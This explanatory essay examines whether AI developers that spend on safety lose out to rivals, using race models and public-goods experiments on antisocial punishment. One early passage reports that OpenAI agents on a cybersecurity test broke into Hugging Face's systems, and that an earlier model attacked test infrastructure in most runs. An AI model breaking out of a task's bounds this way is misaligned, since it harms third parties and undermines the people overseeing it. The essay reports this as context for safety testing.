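# Whether AI developers that invest in safety are penalised by rivals, markets and governments

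## What safety spending is and what counts as a penalty for it

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. All of them spend something on reducing the risk that these models cause harm, and some spend more than others. Safety investment means the money, computing power and staff time that a developer spends to reduce this risk, and the delays and lost sales it accepts to do so. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether a developer that invests more than its rivals ends up worse off, and about whether rivals, customers or officials ever deliberately make it worse off. This matters because the law still leaves much of this spending to the companies' discretion, and a company that loses by it may stop.

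### What developers spend on

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield when all three were at OpenAI, described responsible development as testing systems for safety and security, evaluating their social impact before release, and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project that falls short. Developers have since put much of this in writing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies, which are published policies on which safeguards a developer will apply at each level of model capability. All twelve companies promised safeguards on the models they deploy, and eleven promised to protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. Only nine stated conditions for halting a planned deployment, and only eight for halting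 development.

The most familiar form of safety spending is testing. In the summer of 2026, some OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then used the hardest tasks from that test to build a new one, which checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of how it prepared its Astra model for release, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the infrastructure in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, without the usual production safeguards. Developers sometimes let outsiders assess risks too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk from AI agents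 that the companies use internally.

Developers also spend money on safeguards that refuse or filter requests. In OpenAI's test of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Users bear some of the burden of these safeguards, as OpenAI warns that the extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including network defence.

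Security is a separate expense. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet, and many research jobs sat idle until engineers moved them to the new set-up. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and puts one of the costs, automated monitoring, at roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing power that runs a trained model) being monitored.

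Delaying a release can cost a developer more than any direct spending on safety. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Finally, a developer can limit what people may use its systems for. Askell and colleagues gave the example of a company that gives up revenue by refusing to build a kind of facial recognition that could undermine civil liberties. A milder current example is OpenAI's decision to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions at first only to a small group of testers.

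### Cost, penalty and sanction

The money a developer spends on each of these measures is an ordinary cost. OpenAI, for example, has to pay for the computing power it uses for monitoring whatever its rivals or the government do. A penalty is any further loss that a developer suffers because it made the investment, whether or not anyone intended the loss. A sanction is a penalty that a rival, customer, politician or agency imposes on purpose.

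In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provided a case to which all three words could apply. It postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January and held back the general release of some new models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It was also moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The six weeks and the reassigned staff are costs. Losing customers to a faster rival in those weeks would be an unintended penalty. If an agency had punished the company for the delay by cancelling a contract, that would have been a sanction.

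Lost sales can be part of a firm's safety spending, if it knowingly gives them up, or a penalty for that spending, if it later loses them to a competitor. Whether safety spending puts a firm at a disadvantage depends on what its rivals spend. If every developer used the same share of its computing power for monitoring, none would lose ground through it. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, generally do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces have raised the minimum standard for all of them.

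A developer can be penalised in four ways. One is competitive disadvantage, the loss of sales, speed, funding or staff to rivals that spend less on safety. The first company to market can lock in users who find it hard to switch, and can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers first. A cautious company risks losing these advantages. The size of the loss is uncertain because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues concede that a first-mover advantage in AI may prove weak.

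Peer pressure occurs when other developers or shared business partners press a firm to drop a safety practice or keep quiet about it. A reputational attack is a public campaign or accusation meant to lower a firm's standing because of its safety stance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive and an interested party, claims that the company has faced something like this. He writes that its warnings and its advocacy of regulation get it accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, which means bending the rules in one's own favour. The remaining channel is regulatory retaliation, the use of state power against a firm because of its safety limits or its statements about safety. The obvious candidate is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models.

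A developer can suffer a competitive disadvantage, such as lost market share, without anyone intending to harm it. An attack or an act of retaliation is always carried out by someone, so it also raises the question of motive.

### Who gets the benefit

The main theoretical reason to expect a penalty lies in who gains from safety. Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others, and by whether a supplier can keep out those who do not pay. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, illustrate the four combinations with examples on a world scale:

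| | A supplier can keep non-payers out | Nobody can keep non-payers out |
|---|---|---|
| **Use leaves less for others** | Private good: an oil reserve | Common good: fish in the ocean |
| **Use leaves as much for others** | Club good: a satellite network | Public good: a stable climate |

A lower chance of an AI disaster is a public good, like a stable climate. Everyone benefits from it, including rivals that spent nothing on safety. Blomquist and colleagues infer that markets may supply too little AI safety, because a company pays the full cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit. Each developer and each country is therefore tempted to free-ride, or benefit from protection that others pay for.

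The same problem arises with individual products as externalities, which are effects on people who have no part in the sale. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which recalled more than 8,000 cars in 2018 over a possible brake fault. Failing brakes endanger both the driver, who chose the car and might pay more for better brakes, and pedestrians, who are not Volkswagen's customers and have no way to pay it for them.

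Let *c* be what a safety measure costs the developer, *b* what the developer earns back from it through higher sales, a better reputation and fewer lawsuits or fines, and *B* the benefit to everybody, including the developer. A company that looks only to profit adopts the measure when *b* > *c*, but society is better off with it whenever *B* > *c*. When *b* < *c* < *B*, society would benefit from the measure, but a company that adopts it on its own loses money.

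Liability law and regulation are partly meant to raise *b* towards *B*. Askell and colleagues doubt that they do this well for AI, because buyers can seldom judge how safe a complex model is, harms such as declining trust in online information are too diffuse to pin on one company, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers as a deliberate worst case. They do not find this assumption plausible, because the people who run and work at these companies also care about what their products do.

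Not all safety work falls into the gap. Allan Dafoe, founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI and later at Google DeepMind, argued in *AI Governance* (2020) that intense competition pushes developers to cut corners on safety. One reader objected that buyers of cars and baby products gladly pay extra for safety, and that manufacturers advertise it. Dafoe replied that they were using the word differently. Some safety is part of a product's performance, and competition encourages it where it helps a firm win customers. He suggested using "safety" only for what remains once everything that improves performance has been taken out. This remainder protects the developer and perhaps the world, but buyers have little reason to pay for it.

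The reader had also argued that externalities were the whole problem, because competition would do no harm if advanced AI endangered only its makers and their customers. Dafoe agreed that externalities make matters much worse, but said that to keep up with rivals, a firm may rationally accept more danger even to itself.

Astra has both kinds of safety feature. A model that stays within the scope of its instructions is a better product, and customers who have seen an agent exceed its instructions will pay for one that doesn't. A filter that interrupts an engineer's legitimate work to protect a third party's network is only a hindrance to that engineer. So when a developer with a reputation for safe products sells well, this is good evidence that the market rewards product safety, but fairly poor evidence about whether it rewards measures that protect third parties. Much of the disagreement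 over whether safety is profitable comes from people thinking of different kinds of safety.

### Telling a penalty from bad luck

Calling a loss a penalty for safety spending involves two claims about its cause. The first is that the same firm, at the same time, would have avoided the loss if it had spent less on safety. The second is that safety was the reason for the loss, rather than something else that accompanied it.

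Suppose a developer, Alder, holds back a model for a month of extra testing, and its largest customer, a bank, leaves during that month. The loss could have any of three causes, which would look the same from outside. The bank may have just merged with a group that buys all its AI elsewhere, in which case it would have left anyway and Alder was not penalised for investing in safety. The bank may have needed the model that month and a rival had one ready, in which case Alder lost the customer because of the delay, and the loss is an unintended penalty. Or officials may have warned the bank off because they disliked Alder's caution, in which case the loss is a sanction.

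The second part of the test matters when somebody has acted on purpose. Suppose the officials moved against Alder because its chief executive had insulted a minister while defending the testing. The loss passes the first part, since there would have been no quarrel without the testing, but the officials' motive was the insult. Real critics can be hard to classify for the same reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but argues that nobody should entrust Amodei with so much power over its pace. Karpf is publicly attacking the head of a company known for its safety stance, but the objection is to his power.

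The first part is difficult because nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done if it had spent less. Comparing it with other companies is only partly helpful, because a developer with a comfortable lead can be more cautious, so safety and success may go together even though neither caused the other. Sometimes only the firm knows what it would otherwise have done. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders would need the company's original plans to check this.

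Timing is the weakest evidence of all, and it can mislead in either direction. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day its training delay made headlines, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical personal newsletter Tech Trenches. Index funds had to buy the stock that day because the index provider MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. *Same Song, New Ticker* admits that it doesn't know how much of the rise was due to the announcement, yet concludes that the market did not see the delay as a cost. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because the shares might have risen further without the announcement.

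### Four answers

One view is that competition penalises safety, because rivals that spend less on it move faster or sell more, and the careful firm falls behind even though nobody wishes it harm. A second view is that people punish those who contribute more. Experimenters use the term "antisocial punishment" for paying to harm someone who gave as much as or more than oneself to a public good, and a cautious developer might provoke the same reaction. Others hold that safety pays, since customers, staff and investors prefer a careful company, and Amodei hopes for a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety. A fourth view is that careful companies are penalised for their power, politics or manners rather than for their safety work.

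## The view that competition penalises safety

The argument that competition alone penalises a careful developer rests mostly on mathematical models. They give good reasons to expect a penalty, though some hold only in a particular kind of race.

### Skimping on safety to win

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

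A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill largely determines who wins, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

The equilibrium is the set of choices at which no team can gain by changing only its own. Take the case in which teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *e* times its safety level. Against this, its own AI becomes more dangerous, which matters only if the team would have won anyway. Among *n* equal teams the chance of that is 1/*n*, so the loss is ε/*n*. Gain and loss balance when

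safety level = μ / (*e* × *n*),

and if this comes to 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, both teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team raises its level to 0.7, the chance of disaster falls to about 44%. The added safety is a public good, and most of the benefit goes to the other team. The careful team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 32% and its expected payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.22, while its rival's payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.34.

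Adding more teams lowers safety further. With five teams, the safety level drops to 0.2, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5 in the two-team example, both teams take full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know more about each other. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2 and *e* = 1:

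| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. When every team's capability is public, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, so it must cut them when the second team is close. However, when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, extra teams can lower the risk slightly, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team seldom beats many others. At μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

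### A race in rounds

Teams in that model choose their safety level once. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, instead modelled a race of many rounds, in which developers also earn money along the way. In each round a developer either follows safety precautions (SAFE) or ignores them (UNSAFE). The model has these parts:

- A safe developer pays a cost *c* per round and needs *W* rounds to finish.
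- An unsafe developer pays nothing extra and works *s* times as fast, so it needs only *W*/*s* rounds.
- The two developers' products earn a total of *b* per round, which they split in proportion to their speed.
- The first to finish wins a prize *B*, and developers that finish together share it.
- A developer that always ignores safety loses everything with probability *p*.

The income from a single round, before the prize and the risk of disaster, follows from the first three parts. This is the simplified version that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, use:

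| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*s*+1) − *c* |
| **UNSAFE** | *sb*/(*s*+1) | *b*/2 |

If each developer sticks to one choice for the whole race, two safe developers finish together and each gets half the prize, or *B*/2*W* per round. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets the whole prize in fewer rounds, or *sB*/*W* per round, but keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. The safe developer gets no prize.

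Han and colleagues often illustrate the model with *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 and a prize worth 100 per round (*B*/*W* = 100). With a disaster probability of 0.6, the average payoffs per round are:

| Developer | Rival | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 50 + 2 − 1 | 51 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.4 × (150 + 2.4) | 60.96 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.6 − 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0.4 × (75 + 2) | 30.8 |

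A developer earns more by ignoring safety whether its rival is careful (61 against 51) or not (31 against 0.6). Both developers therefore skimp on safety and earn 31 each, although they would have earned 51 each if both had been careful, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The penalty for staying safe against an unsafe rival is 30.4, because the developer earns 0.6 instead of the 31 it would have earned by skimping too.

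The result depends on how likely a disaster is. When the prize is large enough that *b* and *c* don't matter, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if *p* > 1 − 1/*s*, which is 0.33 in the example. Han and colleagues then simulated a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better. In the simulation, safe behaviour wins out only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78. They call the range between 0.33 and 0.78 the dilemma zone, where all developers would be better off being careful but hardly any are. Below 0.33, developers do best if they all take the risk. That lower limit is based only on the developers' own payoffs and leaves out harm to people outside the race, so it should be treated with some care.

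The prospects for safety are better in the upper part of the dilemma zone than in the lower part. At *p* = 0.7, a developer facing a safe rival earns 51 by staying safe and about 46 by skimping on safety. If the rival skimps, the developer earns 0.6 by staying safe and 23 by skimping too, so it has reason to stay safe only if it trusts the rival to do the same. Han and colleagues also tested a strategy that starts out safe and then copies the rival's last move. This strategy supports cooperation in many repeated games, but it made no difference in a short race with a big prize.

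A little experimental evidence suggests that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a two-player race. The game lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Choosing Unsafe always earns more in that round, but each Unsafe choice adds to the risk of losing everything at the end. Participants chose Unsafe more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This is weak evidence about AI developers, because companies have boards, lawyers and reputations that participants in a game lack. It does suggest that being behind creates some of the pressure to act unsafely, in addition to any general taste for risk.

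### More firms and racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents the most recent of the main models. In the model, firms compete to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

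When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm spends a smaller share on safety and more on speed, which makes AGI more dangerous if it arrives. This agrees with what Armstrong and colleagues found in most of their cases, though here the effect arises because each firm must divide its budget between safety and speed.

The model also has a critical number of firms below which they expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, they still race, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different argument. Because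 the same catastrophe appears in every competitor's payoffs, it cancels out when each decides how long to wait, so making the catastrophe worse does not slow the race.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on danger changes at the same critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources let them invest more in safety as well as speed, but when there are many, extra resources make the race more dangerous. A rule that limits every firm's computing power could therefore reduce safety spending in a concentrated market.

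Bueno de Mesquita points out that a developer building AI quickly may sincerely want rules for the whole industry, because common rules relieve the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. Racing is therefore consistent with asking for regulation, though critics often see bad faith when a developer warns about AI while building it quickly. The argument doesn't show that any particular company is sincere.

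### Whether rivals would slow down too

One result from the same model counts against the simplest version of this view. According to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. A promise that the company can drop next quarter gives rivals no reason to change their plans.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI labs and finds that when one slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, the other two reduce their speed by less, so some of the possible gain in safety is lost. According to Gan, the response depends on how the prize is structured, and rivals may not slow down at all. In the paper's illustrative scenario, three racing labs pass through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, compared with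 69 months under a common rule. The scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure Gan takes from another group's worked example and does not treat as an estimate.

Much also depends on whether stopping makes a firm safer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and both firms keep earning money while they pause. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. At moderate levels, racing and a careful pace are both stable, and when the danger is high, only the careful pace is. This contradicts the claim that the risk of catastrophe never deters firms from racing. In this model, a leader that pauses lowers the risk to itself, whereas a firm that expects its rival to cause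 the same catastrophe anyway gains nothing by waiting.

Suppose that two firms' profits would each grow by 10% a year if both raced, and that safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Keeping pace with safety research then lowers their profit growth by 5 percentage points a year. If racing carries a disaster rate above 5% a year, both firms would rather both go slowly than both race. Either might still be tempted to pull ahead on its own.

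Two heads of AI companies have described their position in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In the paper's model, a firm facing high enough risk wants to stop exactly when its rival stops. Both firms carry on until disaster if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop, but they almost always stop if there is enough trust between them.

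These papers also cast doubt on the finding in *Racing to the precipice* that knowledge about rivals is dangerous. The teams in that model choose only once, so what they learn about a rival can't help them to coordinate. When firms can watch each other and respond, a firm that slows down can see whether its rival does the same. Fudenberg and Koh find that a careful pace is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Openness doesn't always help, since a firm that can quickly detect a rival's stop may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. On balance, though, knowing what rivals are doing is more useful to cautious AI companies than *Racing to the precipice* suggests, because the companies interact repeatedly.

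### The size of the prize

In the race modelled by Han and colleagues, the worst payoffs come from the prize for finishing first. When the race is long and the prize is small, developers earn most of their money from ordinary sales along the way. If the prize falls from 100 per round to 0.01 and everything else stays the same, two safe developers earn about 1.0 each, slightly more than the 0.97 that one of them would get by cutting corners on safety. A safe developer facing an unsafe rival earns 0.6, when it could have earned 0.8 by being unsafe too. It therefore loses about a quarter of its income by being careful, compared with 98% in the short race.

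In Han and colleagues' simulations of long races, safe developers and those that copied their rival's last move did better than unsafe ones at the same disaster probability of 0.6. In some long races, developers were more careful than was good for them as a group, and regulators would have done better to encourage risk-taking.

Gan tried to measure how much the prize matters by removing it in a model. The labs still raced somewhat, since each bore only part of the danger it created, but over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule disappeared. With a starting risk of 25%, 69% of the gap disappeared. These figures probably overstate the prize's effect. Removing the prize closes less of the gap if the labs are first made to bear all the danger they create, and averaging the two orders gives 65% and 44% respectively. Gan also set the strength of the contest for the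 prize so that labs would race at an assumed speed, which attributed to the contest any racing that the other forces could not explain.

Besides customer lock-in, *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) points to two sources of first-mover advantage in AI: the data a company collects from its users and the use of its current models to build the next ones. By contrast, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate what the winner would gain and that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which would undermine the comparison to a prisoner's dilemma.

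Releasing second can even be an advantage. In a model by Choi and colleagues, two firms each decide whether to release an AI product now or test it privately and release it later. An early release wins market share, but it also shows everyone whether the product is safe. If the two products are built in similar ways, the firm that waits learns about its own product while its rival bears the risk. When the first-mover advantage is strong, both firms may release too early. When the product is more likely to be unsafe, they may instead wait too long, each hoping the other will go first. At still higher risk, neither releases, which is also best for the two firms jointly. Some delay on safety grounds may therefore do a developer little harm or even help it.

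### Whether safety slows a developer down

Han and colleagues assume in their model that safe developers are slower. The size of the gap hardly matters as long as whoever finishes first takes the prize. If the unsafe developer is only 1% faster, it still takes the whole prize, and its safe rival earns about 1 per round when it could have earned 21 by skimping on safety too. If the two are exactly as fast as each other, they share the prize, and the safe developer earns 51 per round to its rival's 21.

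This sudden jump is a simplification. Real research involves luck and differences in skill, so a company that is 1% slower does not always lose. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a careful team can still win if it is capable enough, and a small extra precaution only slightly lowers its chance of winning. Their model is therefore the better guide to minor safety measures, while the other is more useful for thinking about a delay long enough to decide who comes first.

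Safety work that Dafoe would count as performance may not slow a developer at all. The models concern other safety work, such as an extra month of testing or moving computing power from research to monitoring. How much such measures usually slow a developer has to be measured, because it can't be determined from the models.

### Buyers who care about safety

Developers in the Han model split their sales according to speed alone, so no customer prefers the safer product. If every customer did, a safe developer would take all the sales and earn 3 per round after paying for safety. In the short race with a large prize, its unsafe rival would still finish first and take the prize, whereas the safe developer would have earned 31 by skimping on safety. In the long race with a small prize, the safe developer's 3 per round would exceed the 0.8 it would earn if both developers skimped. Customers who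 prefer safety can therefore protect a careful company when ongoing sales are most of what it could win, but not when a rival can win something much bigger by finishing first.

In other models, users choose whether to trust and adopt an AI system. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), developers also choose whether to comply with safety rules, and the paper's central claim is that discerning users are vital for regulation to work. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated interactions between users and developers. Some users always adopt, some never do, and others decide based on the developer's past behaviour. Safe development costs more, but it can pay over time because users may abandon a developer that has harmed them. Even so, unsafe developers can survive or take over when enforcement is weak, so users' distrust does not replace regulation.

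Such models also depend on users learning whether a product was safe. That is plausible when a chatbot gives bad advice, because the user sees the result, but much less plausible for safeguards that protect third parties. If a developer wants customers to reward it for those safeguards, it needs some way to prove that it has them.

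## The view that people punish those who contribute more

The second view is that some developers would spend resources just to hurt a careful rival, which no developer in the race models does. This view rests mainly on laboratory games in which players can pay to punish each other.

### The public goods game

The standard game has four players, who each receive 20 tokens that are worth real money. Each player decides how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a group project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who put nothing in. If players give either everything or nothing, they earn:

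| Who gives all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 20 |
| One player | 8 | 28 |
| Three players | 24 | 44 |
| All four players | 32 | – |

A player earns 12 tokens more by keeping everything than by giving everything, whatever the others do, but all four are better off if everyone gives than if no one does. In the terms used earlier for safety spending, a full contribution costs *c* = 20, returns *b* = 8 to the giver and is worth *B* = 32 to the group.

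Some versions add a second stage, in which players see what each of the others gave and can pay to reduce one another's earnings. Each token spent takes three from the target. Suppose three players give everything and the fourth gives nothing. If each contributor spends four tokens punishing the free-rider, the free-rider loses 36 of 44 tokens and ends up with 8, compared with the 32 that contributing would have earned. The free-rider can also spend tokens to punish the contributors.

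### Sixteen cities

In earlier experiments of this kind in the United States and Western Europe, the punishment stage always raised contributions. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann et al. (2008) ran the game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. Groups kept the same members throughout and played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. The students were anonymous, and nobody learned who had punished them. Herrmann et al. called a punishment antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

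Players punished free-riders to a broadly similar degree everywhere. Antisocial punishment varied far more. It was rarest in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and heaviest in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some cities players punished contributors as harshly as free-riders. Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, differed accordingly:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
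| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Contributions tended to be lower in cities with more antisocial punishment. Across all 16 cities, the rank correlation between the two was −0.90, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The pattern also held between groups in the same city, where each additional point of antisocial punishment in a group's average was associated with about 1.3 fewer tokens contributed per player, and each additional point of punishment for free-riding with about 0.5 more. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities, though only weakly in some, and made no significant difference in the other five.

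Antisocial punishment seems to have done harm mainly through its effect on free-riders. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013), in *Homo homini lupus?*, a review of the research, point out that in 12 of the 16 cities, players who received antisocial punishment did not then give less. They may have assumed that it came from a contributor who wanted more from them. Low contributors who lost tokens to punishment tended to give more in the next round, but they raised their contributions much less in cities where players also punished contributors. They had less reason to give more if that would not protect them. If developers behave in the same way, an attack on a careful company may do harm mainly by giving the companies watching less reason to follow its example.

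In most cities, players spent less on antisocial punishment the more the target had given, so people who gave far more than the punisher were punished less than those who gave the same or slightly more. Some punishers may have wanted to push the target to give more. Still, according to The Conversation's *Why we sometimes hate the good guy*, roughly 20% of all punishment in such studies falls on the most cooperative members of a group.

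Herrmann et al. also examined whether antisocial punishment was related to a country's norms of civic cooperation and its rule of law. They measured civic norms with a survey that asks people how justifiable they find tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging, and the rule of law with an index of confidence in contracts, the police and the courts. Antisocial punishment was harsher where either was weak, even after they controlled for the other. Players also punished free-riders more where civic norms were strong.

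These are correlations across only 16 groups of students. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers, who reanalysed the data in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, note that a readiness to punish contributors might weaken the rule of law, or that something else might cause both. Poorer countries also had more antisocial punishment. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that hostility to contributors is a fixed part of human nature and must be equally strong in every industry.

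### Revenge

A free-rider who has lost tokens to punishment can guess that a contributor was responsible. Herrmann et al. found that, overall, players who were punished in one round spent more on punishing contributors in the next. The effect was clear in seven cities, weak in two, and indistinguishable from chance in the other seven.

In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let players strike back at those who had punished them. Contributors became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all. This result may depend on players being unable to talk. When Andrighetto et al. let players communicate, the chance to strike back did not lower cooperation, and groups that could talk contributed and earned more whether or not their members could strike back. Companies can talk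 to each other, so the breakdown that Nikiforakis found is a poor forecast of what would happen between them.

Revenge cannot be the whole explanation either, because, as Bryson and colleagues point out, some players punish contributors in the first round, before anyone has done anything to them. Revenge also requires provocation, and a developer that quietly spends more on testing does not provoke its rivals. One that publicly criticises their testing, or lobbies for rules that would bind them, arguably does, and their hostility may then be a response to the criticism or lobbying.

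### Resentment of a raised standard

Generous people can also make others feel judged. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2011) asked 47 students who ate meat for three words that came to mind when they thought of vegetarians, and 47% gave at least one negative word, such as "self-righteous" or "annoying". The students saw only a small moral difference between vegetarians and meat-eaters, but they expected vegetarians to see one about nine times as large. Those who expected harsher judgement tended to choose more negative words (a correlation of −0.52).

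To test whether feeling judged causes the hostility, Minson and Monin then asked 255 other students to rate vegetarians on ten traits. Those who first had to think about how vegetarians would judge them gave slightly worse ratings (3.79 against 3.62 on a seven-point scale, where higher is more negative). They also defended meat-eating a little less strongly afterwards. Minson and Monin suggest that after rating vegetarians more harshly, these students felt less need to defend themselves.

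An earlier experiment by Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, which Minson and Monin describe, shows that people are most likely to react this way when they have already made the opposite choice themselves. Participants judged a person who had refused to pick a suspect from a line-up in which the obvious culprit was the only Black man, and who called the task offensive. Observers liked this person better than one who had accused the suspect, but participants who had already accused the suspect themselves disliked the person who refused. By the same logic, a developer that holds back a model for safety reasons should expect more resentment from companies that have already released a similar one than from people with no product of their own.

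The evidence for this motive is limited because the students only had to write words or tick boxes. The experiments therefore show disapproval, but not a willingness to give something up to harm someone. The effect in the second experiment was also small.

### Rivalry to be chosen

The motive closest to business is competition for partners. If people prefer generous partners, someone who wants to be chosen can either give more or make generous rivals look worse. In *Why hate the good guy?* (2018), Pleasant and Barclay ran an experiment to test whether people use antisocial punishment to make generous rivals look worse.

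The Association for Psychological Science's *"You're Making Us Look Bad!" Why the Best Cooperators Sometimes Get Punished* describes an experiment in which groups of four played five rounds of a public goods game. The experimenters doubled all donations and split them equally. After each round, a player could pay $1 to take $3 from another. In half of the groups, a fifth person watched and then chose one of the four as a partner for a further game in which both could earn more. The other groups had no observer and nothing to compete for.

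Players who were competing to be chosen by the observer punished contributors much more, and their average donations did not rise over the five rounds. In the groups without an observer, donations rose every round and most punishment fell on people who gave little. Pleasant and Barclay ruled out differences in contributions, retaliation for earlier punishment and confusion about the rules as explanations for the result.

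This is the best evidence for applying the second view to companies, because the experimenters created the rivalry themselves and it changed how players behaved. The rivalry also helps explain the behaviour, since a player who punishes the top contributor harms the group but improves his or her own chance of being chosen by the observer.

Sylwester and colleagues broaden this idea, proposing that people use antisocial punishment as a form of aggression to gain status within their group. Each token a punisher spends takes three from the target, so a punisher who loses money overall still gains relative to the target. Herrmann et al. also list motives that involve no rivalry, including suspicion of anyone who seems too generous and a wish for everyone to behave alike.

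### Can hostility to contributors last?

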